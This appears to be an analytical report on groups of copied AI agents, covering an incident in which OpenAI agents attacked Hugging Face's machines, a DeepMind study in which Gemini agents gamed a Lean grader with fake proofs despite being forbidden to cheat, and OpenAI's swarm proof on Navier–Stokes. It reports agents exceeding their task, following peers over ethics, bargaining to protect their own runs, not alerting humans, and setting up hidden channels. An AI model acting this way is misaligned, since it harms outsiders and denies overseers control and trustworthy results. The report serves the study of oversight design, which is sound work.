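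These agents resemble Shulman's emulated workers, who would accept deletion for a cause, but they did not treat their own runs as worthless. They bargained, delayed and looked for reasons why they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment saw several others try it. When its turn came, it decided that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit to the group, and it removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. A group with a fully shared goal would only have needed to work out whose run was worth least, without recruiting or pressuring anyone.

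### The few that declined

At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. They knew that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether attacking it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent justified continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents treated their peers' conduct as permission, a more dangerous kind of conformity than choosing the same branch name.

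Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised another agent's activity as malicious and refused to take part. A second agent continued with the attack but avoided a step that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines. About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack, but they didn't necessarily object to it, since many may have finished their runs before it began.

A single objection could stop an agent that asked for one. One agent considered using an email account that wasn't its own to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The group had a working procedure for stopping a member, but rarely used it to raise ethical objections.

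No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the records found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. Hugging Face therefore got almost none of the protection that dissenting employees can give to outsiders, although each agent had enough information to see that the attack was wrong.

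### How far to trust the account

The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose records they held, so they had good evidence of who wrote what. Interpreting the records was harder because they had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records, many of which ran to millions of tokens. No one could read all of this, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

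Wijk and colleagues found that these assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. They warn that the anecdotes may therefore overstate how well the group coordinated or how charitable its motives were. They also can't rule out that the assistants deliberately misled them. Such a bias would especially affect the stories of sacrifice. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable, since they depend less on interpreting an agent's motives.

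OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it did not let the investigators question the research model itself. The investigators accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their wording, but they stand by their conclusions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

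### Cheats and objectors among 100 copies

Agents disagreed much more in a study that Google DeepMind published in September 2026. According to tbreak, a technology site, the researchers ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same parameters and core instructions but different mathematical personas. The researchers told the agents that they were peers at a scientific conference, asked them to collaborate on 71 problems, and forbade cheating. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean so that a computer could check them. They could use a public board, private messages and a library that automatically stored every proof the grader accepted.

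The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found that it could make the grader accept a trivial statement in place of the real conjecture. The grader added the fake proofs to the library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the trick. The agents finished the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, about twice the earlier rate, although these problems were presumably harder.

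| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Cheated readily | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed the cheating | 62% |

Of the agents that noticed, 63% objected and 37% cheated. One objector examined the library and told three others that they had "been swindled". Another confirmed the flaw on its own machine, declined to use it, warned everyone, reported it to the organisers and left. Others boycotted the task or demanded that the agents that cheated lose their credit. These agents gave up any chance of further credit to defend a rule. The volunteers in the Hugging Face incident also made a sacrifice, but they gave up their runs to help other agents break a rule.

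Agents with the same parameters ended up in opposing camps, and several differences between them could explain this. The largest was in information, since most agents never learned that anyone was cheating. The personas may also have made some agents care more about mathematical honesty, though it isn't clear from the press reports whether particular personas favoured particular camps. Chance may have mattered too, because agents read their own notes before making their next decision. If one agent happens to write that cheating is wrong and another records the trick as a breakthrough, a small difference in the first few words could grow into settled, opposing positions.

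Experience changed some agents' minds about cheating. The first agent to submit an accepted proof got the credit permanently, so an honest agent could spend half an hour on a problem and find that a cheat had already claimed it. One agent that had first feared punishment saw others go unpunished and decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to beat the cheats with real mathematics, but started cheating after losing a problem to one of them. Copies that had these experiences at different times had different reasons to cheat.

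The credit rule also created a conflict of interest among agents that had been told to collaborate. If the researchers had counted only the group's total of genuine proofs, a fake proof would have gained its maker nothing and there would have been no race. This may partly explain why the two groups behaved so differently. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent's trick could help all the others. In DeepMind's study, each fake proof took a problem away from everyone else, so the objectors had a self-interested reason to object. They may still have acted on principle, as the agent that left seems to have done. The models, instructions and training also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered most.

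Rerunning the study, for example with 100 agents that all had the same persona or with no individual credit, would help to separate these explanations. Both tbreak and The Next Web report that the split reappeared in independent runs, so it was not a single accident. Such a split may be less likely among copies of a superintelligence, which would presumably all notice the fake proofs, but they would still have to decide whether to join in.

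### Rules for a swarm

The objectors failed to stop the cheating because they couldn't remove fake proofs from the library or punish anyone, and because nobody read their complaints until the run was over. According to tbreak, the study calls this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

The DeepMind researchers doubt that repairing the grader would be enough, since the agents could keep looking for new flaws. They draw instead on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. The library was also a shared resource, and fake proofs polluted it. The researchers propose three institutions that Ostrom found in successful communities: penalties that grow with repeated offences, ways to resolve disputes, and a say for members in making the rules. For example, a swarm might first withdraw a fake proof, then suspend its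 author from the library, and expel the author only if it cheated again.

They also argue against cutting off communication. According to The Indian Express, they think agents without a permitted channel will set up a hidden one, and that developers should provide attractive channels that people can monitor. Agents had spread the trick through the library and message board, but honest agents had also discovered it there and warned others. The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support, since those agents were not supposed to have any channel.

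Self-government does not always protect outsiders, because a group of copies can enforce bad rules very well. Going by the reported shares, the DeepMind agents that had noticed the cheating would have voted against it by 24 to 14, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident would probably have voted overwhelmingly for the attack. Somebody outside the group therefore has to read the complaints and be able to act on them.

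### Ten thousand agents and one proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of its agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, and they had a proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, with a different model, took another 17 hours.

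All the agents in the search ran on one internal model, but OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version partway through. The agents working on this problem sent 2.7 million messages. Even if the successful group sent all of these, each of its agents averaged only about three messages an hour. The agents generated about 48,000 tokens for every message, so they spent most of their effort thinking and calculating rather than talking.

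The agents organised only part of this themselves. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, 许's report on an interview with Noam Brown, says that agents can divide work, check one another's results and form hierarchies without instructions. But OpenAI's staff decided which problems to work on, split the agents into groups, and asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used software to collect the best ideas from each, and passed them to other groups. They also moved agents to this problem after a group of nearly 100 solved a related one in about 50 hours.

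Separating the groups probably protected them from conformity, since 10,000 copies on one message board might have settled on the same unpromising approach. It also means the run was a partnership between copies and human managers. The copies did not have to decide for themselves when to abandon an approach, which is one of the harder things for a group to agree on.

Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, plays down their part in the result. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", he told an interviewer, according to Understanding AI. He credits the underlying model's ability, and has no evidence that the work needed as many as 10,000 agents. His view is worth taking seriously because a researcher might be expected to exaggerate the importance of his own speciality. But OpenAI has an interest in advertising a powerful model, and nobody outside the company could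 test his claim.

The 10% is also hard to interpret, because the value of the swarm depends on what would have happened without it. If Ord's estimates for another OpenAI model applied here, a single agent would have needed between one and six years to do what the group did in 88 hours. The swarm's contribution would then be speed, since the model could eventually have found the proof without it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the swarm's cost in the "millions of dollars".

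### Cooperation that came from training

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models were just as easy to copy, but they had learned to think alone and cooperated poorly. In June 2025, Brown compared AI systems of the time to cavemen, because they were isolated and had no civilisation to draw on. Researchers had tried, without much success, to make agents cooperate, often by giving them fixed roles in a strict hierarchy. After OpenAI began training some models alongside other agents, groups of copies divided work, shared discoveries and formed their own structures.

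The agents were copies both before and after this change, so copying can't be what made them cooperate. It is less clear how much of the change came from the training and how much from greater ability. Brown attributes it mainly to the models becoming more general and more powerful. But he also reports that cooperation was difficult to train, which suggests that it did not simply appear as the models improved. A superintelligence might learn teamwork easily, but one trained only to work alone would also have to want to cooperate.

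Training may also explain some of the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have taken requests on the message board as instructions. If so, the willingness to help that OpenAI had encouraged for approved work carried over to strangers on an unapproved board. The agents that volunteered for risky experiments may have said yes to colleagues out of habit, without considering the value of the group.

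According to 许, Brown blames the incident on the models' values, not on their working in a group. Agents that are good at cooperating can cooperate on the right task or the wrong one. That seems correct, but the two problems are connected, because the same training can make agents both more useful to each other and easier to recruit for something harmful. *Understanding AI* adds that outsiders could pose as colleagues and turn such agents against their users. A model that cooperated only with verified copies of itself would be harder to deceive in this way, but it would also work less well with everyone else.

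### What these cases leave out

None of the three reports has a comparison group. To test whether copying helped, researchers would need to run the same task with a similar number of agents built on different models. To compare the copies with people, they would need human teams with the same tools and time. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents on the message board achieved things that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. This is plausible, but nobody gave such an agent the same problem. OpenAI has no smaller run on the Navier–Stokes problem to compare with the large one, and DeepMind's independent runs all used the same kind of group.

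The cases also became known because they were striking. If a company starts a thousand groups of agents and ten cooperate brilliantly, those ten may make the news, while the groups that duplicate each other's work and stop may go unnoticed. Readers would then learn that brilliant cooperation is possible, but not that it happened only 1% of the time. The Hugging Face incident involved the same kind of selection. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators studied the roughly 1,200 that had used the message board. The rest may never have found it, or may have found it and gone back to work, and the records the investigators searched would not include them.
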